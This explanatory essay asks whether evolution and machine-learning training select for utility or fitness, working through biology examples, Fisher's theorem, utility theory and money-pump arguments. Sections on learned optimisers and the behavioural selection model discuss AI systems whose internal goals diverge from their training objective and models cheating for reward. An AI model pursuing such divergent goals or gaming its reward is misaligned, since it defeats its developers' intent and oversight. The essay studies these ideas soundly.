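# Is utility a selection target? Evolutionary fitness and what evolved and trained agents optimise

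## What do fitness, utility and selection target mean?

A selection process keeps some candidates and discards others according to a criterion. In natural selection, the candidates are heritable types of organism, and the criterion is roughly how many offspring they leave. In machine learning, the candidates are possible settings of a model's parameters, and the criterion is a score that the developers chose. Either process can produce agents, which act on their surroundings as if pursuing a goal. That goal may differ from the criterion. Biologists, economists and AI researchers have argued about how the goal and the criterion relate, often using the same words in different senses.

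A rat drinks sugar water because it tastes sweet. The usual view is that rats have a taste for sweetness because rats with that taste found more calories and left more offspring. In this example, the *selection criterion* is the number of offspring left, the selected trait is the taste for sweetness, and the *internal goal* is sweet food. An internal goal is something the animal represents and steers towards when it chooses.

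Saccharin is intensely sweet but has no calories, so it can help test whether animals pursue sweetness or calories. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) made rats choose between saccharin water and intravenous cocaine, and 94% preferred the saccharin. A more direct test compares saccharin with a sugar that has calories. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, a study of fifteen rats with and without a brain lesion, hungry animals came to prefer saccharin to a glucose solution even as the experimenters raised the glucose from 4 to 8 per cent. Other rodents behave differently. The mice in *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons* clearly preferred sucrose to saccharin. According to the review *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*, mice without a working sweet receptor lose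 their preference for artificial sweeteners but keep a weaker one for real sugar. So "sweet food" is a simplified description of what these animals pursue, and they probably also track calories by a route other than sweet taste.

The selection criterion also doesn't determine which trait evolves. Cats are subject to natural selection just as rats are, but they are indifferent to sugar. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken receptor gene. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes two related cases. Several other meat-eating species lost the same gene independently, presumably because they had no use for plant sugars, while hummingbirds, which live on nectar, detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids.

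### Fitness

Fitness measures how many copies a type of organism or gene leaves in a given environment. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) sort out the many such measures in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. *Absolute fitness*, W, is the expected number of surviving offspring an individual produces over one complete life cycle. In a population of constant size, the average W is 1.

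*Relative fitness*, w, compares a type with a reference type whose fitness is 1 by convention. For organisms that reproduce asexually, a type's expected share of the next generation is

new share = old share × w / (average w in the population).

Suppose half the population has w = 1 and the other half has w = 1.1. The average is 1.05, so the fitter type makes up 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or about 52.4%, of the next generation. This calculation gives only each type's share of the population. If the two types had absolute fitnesses of 0.5 and 0.55, their shares would change in the same way while the population died out.

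Anyone who claims that selection maximises fitness has to say which measure of fitness they mean, because even absolute fitness does not determine what will happen. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the fate of a new mutation whose carriers average 1 + s offspring in a population where everyone else averages 1. For small s, the chance that it escapes early extinction is about 2s, so a mutation with a 5% advantage is lost by chance about nine times in ten. Absolute fitness also does not capture how fast a lineage grows. If a type gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per day and dies at 0.1, each individual leaves two offspring on average and the lineage grows at a rate of 0.1 per day. If both rates double, W is still 2 but the lineage grows twice as fast, which is an advantage after a disturbance has emptied the habitat. Where good years alternate with droughts, a plant whose seeds all sprout at once may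 have the highest expected output in a good year and no descendants after a bad one. Modellers then use the geometric mean of fitness over the years, which is zero if fitness in any year is zero.

*Inclusive fitness* adds relatives. A heritable trait can spread because it helps its bearer to reproduce, or because it helps the bearer's kin, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same trait. W. D. Hamilton put this into mathematics in 1964. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on the reproduction of relatives as well as its own reproduction, with each relative weighted by relatedness. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

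rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins, if there is no inbreeding). A bird that forgoes one chick so that her full sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 1. If she does the same for a cousin she does not, since 1/8 × 3 is less than 0.4. The bird need not know any of this. A disposition to feed whoever grew up in the same nest would do, so long as nestmates are usually siblings.

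### Utility

Economists mostly use "utility" to describe choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard version in the 1940s. They considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and assumed the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two lotteries (completeness). The ranking never runs in a circle (transitivity). If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers (independence). They proved that, under these conditions, one can assign a number to every outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

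An agent's utilities are derived from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bread and bread to cabbage, and is indifferent between bread for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cabbage. If the apple has utility 1 and the cabbage 0, bread must have utility 0.7. The values 10, 7 and 0 would work equally well, because only the ratios of the differences matter. These values define an *as-if utility function*, a function that the agent's choices can be described as maximising, whatever happens inside the agent.

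In everyday talk, and in much writing about AI, a utility function is instead a goal that the agent represents and consults when it chooses. The theorem does not show that an agent has such an internal goal. A participant in the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* similarly notes that theorems of this kind show that an agent must act as if it first worked out probabilities and then picked the best option, but that its machinery need not have separate parts for the two jobs.

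The behaviour of a very simple device can fit a utility function. A thermostat's switching, for example, fits one that peaks when the room is at 20 degrees. In an old-fashioned thermostat, two metals expand at different rates, which bends a strip and opens or closes a contact. No part of the device compares a warm room with a cold one, or looks for another way to heat the room if somebody cuts the wire to the boiler. The setting on the dial might perhaps count as a represented goal in a very thin sense. A seedling that bends towards a window has no such setting. A growth hormone collects on the shaded side of the stem, the cells there lengthen, and the stem tips towards the light.

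Wanting something also doesn't imply that a utility function fits the person's choices. A person can sincerely want to save money, think about it daily, and still make choices that no single utility function fits.

### Reward, loss and the sense in which training selects

Machine learning has selection criteria of its own. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output falls short of the wanted one, for instance how little probability a language model gave to the word that in fact came next. The training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. *Reward* is the number that a reinforcement learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The model acts, a grader or a program scores the result, and the algorithm makes the actions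 that led to high scores more probable in similar situations. (Neuroscientists also call sugar and cocaine rewards, by which they mean the stimulus. In machine learning reward is a number for the training algorithm, and the model itself may never receive it as an input.)

It is not obvious that training counts as selection, because it typically makes many small edits to one network, with no population of models that compete and are eliminated. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection to computations inside the network. They call any computation that influences the model's actions a cognitive pattern, and they say a pattern is selected when it gains influence over what the model does. Their example is a robot with a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when there is trash nearby. If grabbing trash brings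 high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing, including this one.

Training can reinforce only what the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models don't learn certain ways of cheating for reward simply because they never try them during training. Training also acts on a pattern through the behaviour it causes, so two patterns that would produce the same behaviour throughout training earn the same reward. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that such patterns may still lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivations" to describe inputs and outputs, without making claims about mechanisms, so their motivations are closer to as-if utility functions than to internal goals.

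### Adaptation executers

Biologists have had a way to separate these levels since 1961, when the zoologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler had left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had set it off. Mayr called these *proximate* causes. The *ultimate* cause is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection favoured birds that leave when the days shorten. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided the question further by asking how a behaviour's mechanism works, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms.

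Both of Mayr's answers are true of the same warbler, but it is a mistake to treat the ultimate cause as the bird's own goal. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) accused some of their colleagues of making this mistake about people. They argued that selection acts over generations on the design of organisms, and that this design, together with the present environment, produces behaviour. Selection cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation. Organisms are therefore "adaptation-executers", not "fitness-maximizers". To explain why Susan salts her eggs, one should ask what mechanism makes her like salt and how that mechanism suited the need for salt and its supply in the Pleistocene, not how the salt increases her fitness.

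Tooby and Cosmides thought that some evolved mechanisms in people probably work by seeking goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". But they ruled out fitness as a represented goal, and said that such a goal was probably impossible to build into any computational system. The last claim is much stronger than their argument needs.

Tooby and Cosmides were claiming that animals contain no estimate of fitness by which they compare actions. A chess program does compute an estimate of the value of its position and compares moves by it, so it can be trying to maximise that value even though it only executes instructions. One might object that this contrast confuses Mayr's two kinds of cause, but the claim about animals is a claim about proximate machinery, and it could turn out false for some species or some decisions.

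People who think about AI got this idea largely from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which took its title from Tooby and Cosmides and used the taste bud as its main example. Yudkowsky separated the cause of a taste bud (a long run of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced) from its physical form (a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes the animal want more of what it just ate) and from its consequences today (among them, eating too much ice cream). Only the physical form is present in the organism. When calories became easy to get, the consequences reversed, but the taste buds stayed the same. This distinction holds even though Yudkowsky overstates the case when he writes that nobody with the deliberate goal of spreading their genes would eat a cookie unless starving. One cookie would do very little harm to that goal.

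### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied the distinction to machine learning and defined its terms. They define an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser thus depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings. Most image classifiers are not optimisers, although gradient descent optimised them.

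The search may, however, find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is *learned optimiser*. Its mesa-objective is an internal goal, while the base objective, which training used to select the network, is a selection criterion. Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. This is an as-if utility function. Even the bottle cap has a trivial one, which assigns 1 to whatever bottle caps do and 0 to anything else.

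Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors or, just as competently, to the red objects. A *distribution shift* is a change like this one, between the environment in which an agent was selected and the one in which it now acts. Human taste buds went through a distribution shift when sugar became cheap.

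Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their illustration from nature. Plants run on heuristics that selection fixed in advance. Humans also plan, and they plan for things other than the frequency of their genes, as when they decide to have no children. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of getting cheese from a refrigerator. Evolution supplied the author's hunger, but he worked out for himself how to get the cheese. Such a planner is still an adaptation executer, because planning is one of the adaptations. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the parallel with evolution to survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof". That seems about right, since the human case shows that a search process can produce an optimiser with a different objective, but not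 how often gradient descent does so.

### What "selection target" can mean

A *selection target* is something that a process selects for. People use the phrase both for the criterion of selection and for the traits that score well on it. In evolution, the target can therefore mean offspring or a trait such as the sweet tooth, though people dispute whether evolution selects *for* fitness at all. Natural selection does not sort organisms by their utility, so utility could be a target of evolution only in the second sense, if selection by some other criterion favoured agents with utility functions.

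The question of whether utility is a selection target can mean at least three things. The first is whether selection maximises fitness. This concerns the process and the population, and a yes would imply nothing about minds, since a meadow of grasses might be as fit as grasses can get. The second is whether selection favours agents with utility functions. This question must specify whether an agent has to represent a goal or only behave as if it had a utility function, because a thermostat passes only the weaker test. The third is which utility function such agents get. A rat could rank every drink in the laboratory with perfect consistency, and meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, while ranking saccharin first even though it has no calories.

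## Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour helps them survive and reproduce, usually assume that natural selection maximises fitness. They work out which strategy would leave an animal the most descendants and expect the animal to use something close to it. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the claim is ambiguous. It may be about the average fitness of a population or about what each individual does, and it may describe where evolution comes to rest or only the direction it takes before then.

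### Fisher's theorem

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, published his *fundamental theorem of natural selection* in 1930. For a population whose generations don't overlap, a modern version is

change in mean fitness due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. It is never negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that selection never lowers mean fitness.

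For a gene with two variants, or *alleles*, A1 and A2, the additive part of the variance comes from fitting a straight line to fitness against the number of copies of A1. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so an individual can have zero, one or two copies of A1. Common combinations get more weight in the fit. The slope of the line is the average effect on fitness of replacing one A2 with an A1. The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitnesses on that line. It leaves out anything that depends on particular combinations of alleles.

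Grafen (2018) works through some small cases in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. In the simplest, 40% of the population have no copy of the allele A1 and a fitness of 0.9, another 40% have one copy and a fitness of 1.0, and 20% have two copies and a fitness of 1.1. Mean fitness is 0.98. Each copy adds 0.1 to fitness, so all of the variance in fitness, 0.0056, is additive. The theorem gives a rise in mean fitness of 0.0056 / 0.98, or about 0.0057, which matches the next generation's mean fitness of 0.9857.

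Grafen then raises the fitness of individuals with two copies from 1.1 to 1.2. The formula now gives a rise of 0.0114, but mean fitness goes up by only 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random, and by 0.0220 if each one fertilises itself. Fitness no longer changes by the same amount with each copy, so the mean depends on how the alleles pair up as well as on how common they are. Self-fertilisation reduces the proportion of individuals with one copy, whose fitness in this case is below the average of the other two types, so it would raise mean fitness even without selection.

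Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to changes in gene frequencies. For decades most readers took it to be about the whole change, and they found plenty of counterexamples. Fisher himself published a case of falling mean fitness in 1941. In 1972 George Price worked out what Fisher had meant, and on that reading the theorem is correct, but it does not imply that mean fitness rises. Even if mean fitness never fell, it could stop rising before it reached its highest possible value.

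If crowding keeps a population at a constant size, mean fitness stays at 1 however well adapted the organisms become. Grafen reruns the second case with this restriction. Selection still contributes 0.0114 to the change in mean fitness in the first generation, but the effects of mating and crowding cancel it exactly.

### How selection lowers mean fitness

Selection is *frequency-dependent* when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives two examples from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. In one, bushes bear a lot of fruit. Some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, leaving more water and nutrients for the trees. Growing a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, but while trees are rare, the resources they take from the bushes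 more than make up for it. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

Selection alone can lower a population's mean fitness. Suppose that in a population of bushes, each bush leaves 1.5 surviving offspring and a lone tree leaves 2. In a population of trees, each tree leaves 1 and a lone bush leaves 0.5. A tree always leaves more offspring than a bush in the same surroundings, so trees take over, and mean fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.

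The other example is a cycle among bacteria, some of which make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Both take energy to make, but the toxin kills competitors. Once the toxin-makers have taken over, every surviving cell is immune, so cells that keep the antidote but stop making the toxin grow faster and replace them. With no toxin left, the antidote wastes energy too, and cells that make neither take over. These cells have no protection, so toxin-makers can invade again. No fixed score for the three types could rise at every step, because the last step leads back to the first type. If we read each replacement as a preference, selection here violates transitivity, a condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on rational agents.

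A gene can ruin a species while helping its carriers. Suppose carriers always leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers, but they foul the water, which cuts everyone's offspring by 30% by the time the whole population has the gene. The gene still spreads to everyone because carriers out-reproduce non-carriers at every stage. Mean fitness falls from 1 to about 0.71, and the population then shrinks by more than a quarter every generation. Some genes spread without helping their carriers at all. A *gene drive* passes to more than the usual half of its carrier's offspring, and a commenter under Sotala's post noted that engineered drives can spread to the whole population even when they seriously reduce fitness.

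Mean fitness can also fall without frequency dependence. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model in which it falls even though every combination of two genes has a fixed fitness. As Birch explains, selection favours an allele if its present carriers do well, but sexual reproduction then puts that allele into new combinations, where it may do badly.

### Whether the theorem measures selection

The theorem is true, yet mean fitness can fall, so the debate is now about what the theorem measures. The hawk–dove game illustrates the disagreement. Two individuals meet over a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. In Grafen's version, everyone has five offspring plus the payoff from the game, in which the resource is worth 2.5 and losing a fight costs 5. When a tenth of the population are hawks, hawks average about 7.1 offspring and doves 6.1. Hawks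 therefore spread until they make up half the population, where both strategies average 5.6. The overall average falls from 6.2 to 5.6, even though selection always favoured the strategy that left more offspring.

Grafen also holds the size of this population constant and splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. In every generation before the equilibrium, selection raises mean fitness, but an equal decrease cancels the gain because each genotype now faces more hawks. Grafen counts only the increase as selection. He argues that natural selection has no foresight, so a measure of it should depend on who is reproducing now and ignore how fitnesses will change afterwards.

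Birch objects that selection made hawks more common, so the harm from meeting more hawks is also an effect of selection. Birch also rejects the defence that selection raises mean fitness in a constant environment, where the environment includes the other genes in the population. On Birch's view, such an environment cannot stay constant while selection acts, because selection changes which genes are common.

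Grafen and Birch agree that the theorem is true. Grafen's component is a reasonable measure of how strongly selection is acting at one moment, and he explicitly sets aside the question of maximisation. On that question I think Birch has the stronger argument, because the part that Grafen excludes helps determine where the population ends up.

### Individuals as maximisers

The tree example fits the claim about individuals better. Each tree does better with a trunk than without one, given that its neighbours have trunks. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. One commenter under Sotala's post used this to argue that the trees are no counterexample, since individuals who each do the best they can may well leave one another worse off. So individuals can maximise their own fitness, given what the others do, even when the population's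 mean fitness is far from its maximum.

Grafen has spent many years trying to prove something of this kind in a project called Formal Darwinism. He tries to link Price's equation for gene-frequency change to an optimisation problem borrowed from economics. In Price's equation, a heritable quantity becomes more common to the extent that it is associated with having more offspring. The optimisation problem has a set of feasible *phenotypes*, the traits or behaviours an organism could have, and a quantity to maximise, which is expected fitness relative to the population average.

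Two notions connect the sides. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some heritable quantity, real or merely possible, would change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if some feasible phenotype would spread if it appeared. Grafen then proves four links, which Birch sets out:

- If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
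- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

The proofs need strong assumptions: there is no mutation, each allele has a fair chance of passing to the offspring, and all individuals face the same problems. The original version also assumed that an individual's fitness did not depend on what others did. Grafen later allowed for social interactions by having individuals maximise inclusive fitness, but he still assumed that fitness did not depend on frequency. Gardner and Welch have suggested treating the present mix of phenotypes as part of everyone's environment, in which case the optimum can change from one generation to the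 next.

Birch's main criticism is that having "neither scope nor potential" is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are resistant to malaria, people with two copies have severe anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both alleles in the population at a stable frequency. Children with anaemia are born in every generation, so many individuals at this equilibrium do not have the best phenotype. If everyone instead had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best phenotype and there would be neither scope nor potential. But under random mating, only half of the next generation would have one copy, while a quarter would have two and a quarter none, so the population would immediately leave its optimum.

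Because of these cases, the links do not imply that evolution reaches equilibrium where individuals maximise fitness, which is the claim behavioural ecologists want. Grafen himself has drawn attention to these cases, which do not refute the links.

Peter Hammerstein offers a different defence, comparing evolution to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops, determined by details of the genetics, before it reaches a final stop where each individual's strategy is the best reply to the others'. A mutation that gave resistance to malaria without the anaemia, for instance, would move the population on from a temporary stop. Whether such mutations turn up, and whether the environment stays the same for long enough, are empirical questions. Birch concludes that biologists should look for principles of maximisation that hold under stated conditions, and then show that those conditions held while a particular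 trait evolved. This is much weaker than the textbook assumption, but it would still justify a lot of work on traits that have been under the same selection pressures for a very long time.

### Whether fitness is what selection selects for

Sotala has a more basic objection, aimed at a popular argument about AI. The argument is that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, but humans don't pursue it, so an AI that people optimise for some goal may not pursue that goal either. Sotala denies that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. In his view, selection selects for traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours each one.

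His main example is a breeder who likes light moths. Each of 100 moths has two copies of a colour gene, and 60% of all the copies are the light allele. There are 36 moths with two light alleles, 48 with one of each kind and 16 with two dark ones. The breeder mates all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, or 36, 36 and 8 moths. Each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene. The first group passes on 3,600 light copies, the second 1,800 light and 1,800 dark, and the third 800 dark. That makes 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the frequency of the light allele rises from 0.6 to 5,400 / 8,000 = 0.675.

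There were initially 120 light alleles, so the fitness of the light allele is 5,400 / 120 = 45. The fitness of the dark allele is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. Mean fitness also rises, as expected from Fisher's theorem. The breeder accepted 80% of these moths and, with the same taste, will accept 83.75% of the next generation if the chosen moths mate at random. But the breeder wanted light moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The two fitnesses show how much the breeder's preference helped the light allele. A breeder with the opposite taste would have given the dark allele the higher fitness.

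Sotala argues that the same arithmetic applies when birds do the selecting. Among England's peppered moths, light ones were better hidden from birds than dark ones until factory soot blackened some of the cities and reversed the advantage there. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. One can say that selection favoured fitter moths throughout, even though it favoured dark moths at one time and light moths at another. Sotala concludes that evolution has no single target and selects for traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random".

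A commenter who accepted most of these facts replied that the traits are not arbitrary, because light moths spread when being light helps them survive and reproduce. A breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild the surroundings change first and the favoured colour is whichever one now helps moths reproduce. I find this convincing because it explains why the colour changed when it did, which a list of the favoured colours cannot do.

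The same commenter compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. Training may favour a tactic only until opponents learn to defend against it, though the criterion is always winning. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection first favours bacteria that make the toxin and later favours bacteria that don't, which he compared to rewarding a Go program for winning and then for losing. But making a toxin corresponds to a tactic in Go. Leaving more descendants than rival cells corresponds to winning, and the favoured bacteria do that at every stage of the cycle.

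Sotala also answered that training consistently shapes AlphaGo towards wanting a won board, while evolution gave humans many motives, only some of them closely tied to reproduction. This claim is about what ends up inside the agent, so a constant criterion can't tell us whether it is true. The commenter doubted that it was true even of AlphaGo, and guessed that the program has many drives for different situations on the board.

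It is also doubtful that selecting for fitness differs from selecting for traits. In a cold country, selection favours thick fur and the rule "grow thick fur if it is cold and thin fur if it is warm" equally, because both have the same effects there. Extending the rule to every possible environment would give a complete recipe for high fitness. Evolution cannot select for fitness itself instead of the things that coincide with it locally. Which of these an animal ends up with depends on what mutation supplies and what takes few resources to build and maintain, and the unused half of a rule tends to decay. Another commenter similarly argued that each training step in machine learning works only on the loss for the current batch of examples, so if fitness is too changeable to be a real criterion, the loss may be as well.

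Much of this dispute arises because "target" can mean either the criterion of selection or the traits that score well on it. Sotala's critics are right about the criterion, because relative reproductive success decides which types spread whatever the climate or the colour of the walls. Sotala is also right that the traits that score well vary and sometimes reverse. He agreed with a modest form of the argument about AI, in which a drive keeps operating in the same way when its consequences change, but he objected to the stronger conclusion that behaviour will end up unrecognisable. His evidence for that objection, which includes people's desire for children, is about what humans pursue.

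### Counting the winners

If evolution maximised some quantity, we could ask which organisms have the most of it. The most numerous is probably *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny ocean bacterium with few genes and something like 10^28 living cells. Plants, and trees in particular, have the most biomass. Algae and grasses have the most energy flowing through them, since much of the energy is lost at each step up the food chain. Humans rank low on all of these measures, but they might rank first if we counted all the energy they control, including what goes through power stations and engines.

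The theory of selection gives no reason to prefer one of these measures over the others. Biologists normally compare the fitness of types within a population, where one type's gain in share is another's loss. Trees and ocean bacteria hardly compete for the same places. A mutation that makes a tree taller can spread at the expense of shorter trees, whatever its effect on the total number, weight or energy use of living things.

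### Noise and luck

Even within one population, the fitter type wins only on average. Chance changes gene frequencies in every generation, and it changes them much more in a population of 100 than in one of 10,000. Biologists measure this effect with the *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random fluctuation and is usually smaller than the actual head count. As a rule of thumb, selection has little control over fitness differences smaller than one divided by this number, or about 0.01% for an effective size of 10,000. Chance can therefore make slightly harmful genes common and eliminate slightly useful ones, so selection can't reliably fine-tune an organism beyond that point.

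A mathematical essay, *Selection As Noisy Channel*, restates results of this kind in terms of information. It treats selection as a noisy channel from the environment to the population. Taking an allele from a starting frequency p to the whole population costs −ln p units of information, called nats. For an allele that starts as one copy in a thousand, this is 6.9 nats, or about ten yes-or-no answers. The gain per generation is at most

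½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio),

where the ratio depends on the effective population size. Selection in a small population therefore has less information to work with in each generation.

Noise might sometimes help a lineage in the long run. Suppose a trait slightly reduces its bearers' fitness in normal years but saves the lineage from a disaster every few hundred generations. Perfectly precise selection could remove the trait before the disaster came, but if the reduction in fitness is below the threshold, the trait may last long enough to be useful. This works in theory for certain population sizes and reductions in fitness, but clear natural examples seem to be uncommon, apart from hedges such as seeds that sprout in different years.

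Very strong selection has its own problem when it acts on a noisy sign of quality. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, model a population in which each individual has an inherited quality, represented by a single number. A child's quality is its parent's plus a random mutation. An individual's visible performance is its quality plus a random error, which represents accidents of development and circumstance and is not inherited. In each generation the best performers become the parents, and all parents have the same number of children.

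The modellers vary how many individuals may breed. In a population of 100,000, they can let 10,000 individuals have ten children each, or only ten individuals have 10,000 each. At first, making selection stricter speeds up the improvement in inherited quality. Past a critical point, which depends on the amount of noise, making it even stricter slows the improvement. Being among the few top performers then takes exceptional luck, so the population keeps losing its best genotypes because their carriers were not lucky enough.

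Talyigás and colleagues call this a biological case of *Goodhart's law*, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The comparison depends on their use of "genetic fitness" to mean inherited quality. If fitness means the number of offspring, the lucky individuals are the fittest in their generation. Wild populations also have no goal that the measure could fail to serve. The law fits a breeder better, because a breeder wants good genes and can judge them only by the animals' performance. In this model, a breeder who keeps only the few top performers can get slower improvement than one who also breeds from the runners-up.

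## Does selection favour agents that act as if they maximise a utility function?

Selection can shape how individuals choose even when it lowers the population's mean fitness. According to one popular argument, agents whose choices conflict waste resources and therefore leave fewer descendants or go bankrupt, so the agents that remain should choose consistently, as if they were maximising a utility function. People have made this argument about animals, firms and future AI systems.

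### The argument from wasted resources

Suppose a hermit crab prefers shell A to shell B, B to C, and C to A. Each move uses energy and briefly exposes its soft abdomen. A crab that starts in C will move to B, then to A, then back to C. It has used energy and exposed itself three times to end up in the shell it started with, and nothing stops it from repeating the circuit. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because in the usual version a trader charges the agent a penny for every swap.

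Violating independence can also put an agent at a disadvantage. *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (Fan, Tao and Li, 2022) discusses a survey in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people two choices. In the first, 82% preferred $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

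The conflict is easier to see if each choice is treated as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In each choice, 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes ($2,400 in the first choice, nothing in the second). The other 34 offer the same alternatives both times: either $2,400 on all of them, or $2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last. Anyone who meets the independence condition therefore chooses the same way both times.

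A trader can exploit a woman who answers like the majority. She holds a 34% chance of $2,400 and pays a dollar to swap it for a 33% chance of $2,500. The trader then reveals whether the draw fell among the 66 tickets that win nothing in either gamble. If it did, she has lost a dollar. If it didn't, she prefers the certain $2,400 and pays a second dollar to swap back. Either way, she would have done better to keep her original gamble.

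The argument from selection generalises from cases like these:

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions will accept some series of trades that leaves it with less than it could have kept.
2. Agents that keep less leave fewer descendants, or less of whatever else the selection process counts.
3. After enough selection, the agents that remain therefore meet the conditions.
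4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, those agents have an as-if utility function.

Step 4 is a theorem, and with extra assumptions so is step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about the world.

### Selection theorems

The AI researcher John Wentworth treats this argument as one case of a wider kind. His 2021 post *Selection Theorems* proposes looking for results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will produce in a broad class of environments. He wants these results to establish what an agent's main parts are, what passes between those parts and the outside world, and how the parts relate to the physical system that contains them. In the case above, the parts are a utility function and a probability distribution, which take in the outcomes of bets. Their only relation to the physical agent is that it behaves as if it had them.

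A selection theorem in this sense may prove only that any strategy without some property is *dominated*, meaning that another strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. A conclusion about what selection favours also requires that the selection process find the better strategy and keep it, which evolution often fails to do.

In the comments on his post, Wentworth wrote that the existing theorems have hidden assumptions that are too strong to apply to humans, and that this is why humans don't have a utility function even though evolution selected them. He hopes for better theorems with weaker assumptions. A reader who returned to the post a couple of years later still valued the idea that any argument about coherence should come down to selection, but had seen little new research along these lines.

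### Gaps in the argument

A circular preference lowers an agent's fitness only when the agent meets the options in an order that leads it around the circle. Suppose a crab that completes a full circuit of shells loses 1% of its offspring, but only one crab in a thousand comes across the three shells in the right order. The preference then lowers average fitness by 0.001%, a tenth of the smallest difference that selection can reliably act on in a population with an effective size of 10,000. Consistency also requires nerve tissue to compare options, and that tissue uses energy. If this reduces the crab's offspring by more than 0.001%, selection favours the inconsistent crab. Circular preferences matter more where another agent profits from exploiting them, which makes the problem a game between agents.

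The woman with the lottery tickets can also protect her money without changing either of her answers. Before the draw, she can work out where the two swaps lead, decide to take the 33% chance of $2,500, and stick to that decision when the trader comes back. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. She still violates independence, but she pays the trader only the first dollar, for a swap she wanted. Step 1 therefore has to assume that an agent ignores its earlier plan each time it makes a choice.

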